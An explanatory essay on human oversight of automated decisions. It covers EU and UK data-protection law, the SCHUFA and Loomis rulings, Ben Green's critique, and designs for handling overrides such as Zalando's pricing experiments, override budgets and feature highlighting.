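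These duties don't apply yet. Amendments signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless somebody significantly changes a system's design before then. A benefits agency that buys a high-risk tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applied.

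Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

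The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine decides. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in CJEU (2023), a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. If the decision counted as the lender's alone, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

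The Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders give it a "determining role", according to CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how lenders use it. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another often lends to them after an interview, the same score might be an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second.

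The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists as 22A to 22D. Under the definition in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A signature alone would presumably not count as meaningful involvement, but the definition doesn't specify how much more a person has to do.

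In the United States, the best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had cited COMPAS scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't examine the tool's secret formula and hadn't received an individualized sentence. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence, and required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score.

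### Ben Green's criticism

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies assume abilities that, according to the evidence, people mostly lack. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents Green collected from around the world, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight. Hardly any cite evidence that the oversight works.

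Much of Green's evidence is of the kind described earlier, such as automation bias and harmful overrides by judges. Green adds an older point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An organisation usually adopts a machine because it does better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions.

Green also objects that human oversight makes bad tools look safe. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial-recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen the system. In Green's view, requiring human oversight lets officials and suppliers take credit for a tool's successes and blame its users for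 its failures.

Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. A score must change some sentences to improve sentencing, and judges have no reason to look at one that can't change any. This is a little unfair to the court, because a score could change the outcome in a few cases when combined with other factors, without deciding any of them alone. But the court also defended the sentence by saying that the judge would have imposed it without the score, and if that were true in every case, the score would be useless.

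Frequent agreement with a machine is poor evidence that nobody is really deciding, although some of the official guidance that Green reviews treats it as a sign of this. If a machine is wrong in two cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 times, and one who approves everything agrees 100 times. If a regulator required more than two overrides per 100 cases, most of the extra overrides would be of correct decisions.

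### Testing people and machines together

Green would have agencies justify a tool before using it, instead of relying on staff to correct it afterwards. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the tools became. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the tool is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion. It could let a trustworthy tool run mostly by itself where little discretion is needed, but should keep an untrustworthy tool out of decisions that need a lot. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research showed that the tool improved their decisions.

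The research would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then move on to the professionals who would use the tool. If the results were good, the agency would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments can't use it until the council has discussed a public report and given its approval. The agency would keep recording overrides after adopting the tool.

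Testing people and machine together is the most valuable part of this proposal, and Article 14 doesn't require it. A supplier can give overseers a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether they catch any errors. The proposal's default is weaker, because Green requires evidence that the tool works but lets people decide alone without a similar test. The bail judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied did much worse than an algorithm when they decided without one. An agency that tests a tool should also test its existing procedure.

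### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

A defender of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. The GDPR's safeguards include the right to express a point of view and to contest a decision, and people may value both even when the result stays the same. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to listen, explain the decision and be able to reverse it. An official who can't override the machine can't act on what the person says.

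Green agrees that decisions needing ethical judgement or attention to context should involve people, and that automation can threaten due process if those affected get no notice and no real chance to challenge the result. But a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the time or knowledge to use it.

The right to be heard supports giving somebody the power to override, but that person need not review every case. If an appeals officer reverses eight of a machine's decisions in every 100 appeals, three rightly and five wrongly, accuracy among these cases falls by two percentage points. A legislature might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy to give people a hearing, but it should know how large the loss is and stop describing the appeals officer as a safeguard against error.

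Accountability is a less straightforward reason. People want somebody to answer for a decision, and a machine can't. But the person who signs the decision may have had three minutes to review it and no say in choosing the tool. Accountability therefore also requires naming the officials who adopted the tool, which the public justification Green proposes would do.

### Designs that change which overrides people make

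Neither Green's evidence nor the bail studies show that all overrides are bad. Some judges improved on the algorithm, and car-parts merchants did better than the machine on new products. A good procedure would keep the useful overrides and discourage the rest. Most designs reduce one kind of error, either allowing bad overrides or blocking useful ones, at the risk of increasing the other.

| Design | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
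|---|---|---|
| Two people must separately confirm the machine's answer | Following an incorrect machine | Overriding a correct machine, because either person can reject its answer |
| A forecast blocks the overrides that look worst | Overriding a correct machine | Following an incorrect machine when the forecast lacks the decisive fact |
| Each person gets a limited number of overrides | Overriding a correct machine for small reasons | Following an incorrect machine once the overrides run out |
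| People must give written reasons for departures only | Overriding a correct machine on a hunch | Following an incorrect machine because it takes less work |
| People record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer | Following an incorrect machine without noticing | Overriding a correct machine out of attachment to the first judgement |
| The machine highlights facts and gives no recommendation | Following an incorrect recommendation | Misjudging cases that a formula would get right |
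| People with a good record get wider discretion | Following an incorrect machine that a skilled person would override | Overriding a correct machine, if the good record was luck |

### Zalando's experiments

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando that tested what happens when a company blocks its managers' overrides. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who know the fashion trends in their part of the range, can replace it with a larger discount, but they always choose the same discount for every country.

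The first experiment covered only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance, based on the profit margin the researchers expected at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products in 12 countries, without the managers knowing about the experiment. Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The 237% is probably relative to a small total, because with the overrides in place, half of these products would have made a profit and half a loss.

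In the second experiment, Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days, across the whole range in eight countries. Revenue from products that managers had tried to reprice fell by 38%, while profit from them did not change statistically significantly. Over the whole range, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly, partly because managers had repriced only about 7% of the items.

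The average combined two kinds of override. Blocking the half that a simple forecast ranked better reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though in this experiment the increase could have been chance. The managers evidently had useful knowledge as well as bad habits, and the forecast could partly separate the two. Huelden and colleagues suggest blocking only the overrides that the forecast ranks poorly.

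Such a filter evaluates overrides using the company's own predictions, so it can't account for a good reason that those predictions leave out. If a manager has noticed that a style of boot is going out of fashion but the forecast doesn't reflect this, a large discount will look like a mistake. Two weeks may also be too short to measure the cost of unsold boots, which matters because managers often discount products to clear excess stock.

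A court could hardly let software block a judge's decision, because the law gives that decision to the judge. But it could use a similar forecast to choose which overrides a second judge should review. The second judge could spot unusual facts that justify an override and that the forecast can't take into account.

### A budget for discretion

An organisation can instead limit the number of overrides and let people choose where to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how somebody should spend such a budget. Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the total benefit a person can expect with *n* cases still to come and *k* overrides left. If *n* cases will follow the present one, the person should override now only when the gain is at least

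*V*(*n*, *k*) − *V*(*n*, *k* − 1)

which is what the override would be worth if saved.

Suppose a caseworker has two cases left and one override. In each case there is a 50% chance that overriding would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain 4 units of benefit, and a 25% chance that it would gain 20. A saved override is worth 6 units on average, so in the first case the caseworker should pass up a gain of 4 but take a gain of 20. If the possible gains were 11 and 13 instead of 4 and 20, a saved override would still be worth 6, but the caseworker should take either gain in the first case.

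The best strategy therefore depends on how unequal the gains are. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, people should save their overrides for those cases. When the gains are similar, they should use overrides earlier and more routinely. Multiplying every gain by 100 doesn't change the best strategy, because the value of a saved override rises by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions.

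The model assumes that people know how much each override would gain, but much of the evidence on overrides suggests they don't. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer's overrides were right only 40% of the time and lowered accuracy from 90% to 87%. If the reviewer had a budget of five overrides per 100 cases and chose them no better, two would be right and three wrong, and accuracy would be 89%. The budget would reduce the harm, but the reviewer would have to choose overrides better to eliminate it.

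Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assigned households to emergency shelters or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The placements dated from 2008 to 2014. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no fixed number of overrides, so the study doesn't test an override budget. The researchers fitted a short decision tree to the placements afterwards and counted each departure from it as an override.

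Caseworkers' departures from the tree varied with the supply of places. When more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were about 19% lower. This fits the model, since an override is less of a burden when a place is free, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are more generous when they have more to give. Caseworkers also departed from the tree more often on Mondays, perhaps because difficult cases had waited over the weekend. Pokharel and colleagues present the calendar results as descriptive. These results don't show whether households would do better if caseworkers had a budget.

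A fixed budget of overrides would be hard to defend in court. If a judge had ten overrides a month, a defendant with a strong case on the 30th might go to jail because the judge had already used all ten. A budget could also suddenly become too small if a change in the law made the tool less accurate.

### Reasons for departing from the machine

Requiring written reasons discourages overrides without capping their number. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for some departures from its child-welfare tool. Green lists this arrangement among those that researchers still need to evaluate. There is some evidence that it doesn't stop good overrides, since child-welfare screeners often rejected faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

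Requiring officials to justify only their overrides makes following the machine the easy choice. Suppose an override takes 15 minutes of writing and agreement takes one click. An official with 40 files will make fewer overrides based on hunches, which is the purpose of the rule, but may also accept a doubtful recommendation to save time. Judges already get some protection from blame when they follow a recommendation, and the paperwork would give them another reason to do so. The resulting errors are hard to find because officials who agree with the machine don't have to record their reasons.

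An agency can reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where officials followed the machine. In the worked example, the reviewer followed it in 85 cases out of 100, including four where the machine was wrong. Sampling one in ten of those 85 would find a missed error about once every 250 cases. This finds errors slowly, but officials who know they might have to explain any case have a reason to read all of them.

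Written reasons for overrides also help the people who maintain the tool. If eight judges in a month write that defendants can now reach the courthouse by bus, the tool probably needs correcting. Its maintainers could not learn this from a ticked box marked "professional judgement". Reasons are less reliable as evidence of how a judge reached a decision, because people can write a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

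### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A person who records their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer can't simply copy it. Green cites experiments in which this practice improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. Recording judgements first also distinguishes careful agreement from rubber-stamping. If a reviewer independently reached the machine's answer in 95 cases out of 100, the high rate of agreement isn't suspicious.

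Where an agency later learns the right answer, it can also use the first judgements to count good and bad changes of mind, as researchers did in the dermatology study.

But people may stick to a wrong first judgement, as those doctors often did. The procedure also takes more time, because the person has to decide every case in full. An agency could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgement in only some cases, chosen at random so that people can't pick only the easy ones.

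### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

Another way to prevent people from copying a machine's recommendation is not to show them one. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose an algorithm that reads the whole file and picks out a few facts for a person to weigh. The person makes the entire decision, whereas reviewers using Tan and colleagues' method judge only some aspects of a paper. The person can check the facts, which come straight from the file, and combine them with information the machine doesn't have.

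Guo and Spiess tested the idea in a simulation with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. An algorithm that chose up to ten facts to suit each home cut the simulated reader's loss, a measure of error, by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The loss was also lower than when the reader saw all 43 facts other than the price.

Showing a judge fewer facts can be better, because a true fact can mislead on its own. If a defendant missed a hearing while in hospital, showing only the missed hearing is worse than showing neither fact. A good algorithm would show both or leave both out.

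How people interpret the selection also matters. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm chose these facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value. If the algorithm always highlights past violence, a sophisticated judge can infer from its absence that the defendant has no violent record, but a naive judge will assume an average history of violence. Designers could exploit sophisticated judges' inferences by using an irrelevant fact as a code, for example by highlighting the defendant's street name whenever the risk is low, but naive judges would learn nothing from it. Guo and Spiess show that a policy designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers.

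The simulated readers combined the facts according to a statistical model, which real people do much less well. The judges in Goldberg's study did worse than a simple formula that used the same scores, so a judge with ten well-chosen facts and no prediction might decide worse than one who followed a risk score. Highlighting seems best suited to decisions that no score can settle, such as which conditions to attach to a defendant's release. It would need to be tested with real decision-makers before a court relied on it for other decisions.

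### Wider discretion for people with a good record

If some people override well and others badly, an organisation could give the better ones more freedom to override. Differences in skill among the bail judges lasted to some extent, and the record-keeping that Meehl proposed would help identify the better judges.

However, a short record is weak evidence of skill at overriding. Suppose a court gives wider discretion to any judge who was right in at least 12 of 20 overrides. A judge whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has a 25% chance of qualifying, so in a court with 62 such judges, about 15 would qualify. The court would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish reliably between a judge who is right 60% of the time and one who is right half the time. A merchant can accumulate that many in a season, but many judges would need years.

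Bail records would also be incomplete, because courts usually can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A judge could earn wider discretion through good release decisions and then use it for detentions that nobody can check. The court should therefore widen only the judge's discretion to release.

Discretion to override could depend on the kind of case as well as the person. A car-parts retailer that scored its merchants on all products together would miss their advantage on new ones. It could instead let merchants with a good record on new parts override the machine freely on those parts, but ask them for a reason when they want to keep an old part on the shelf.
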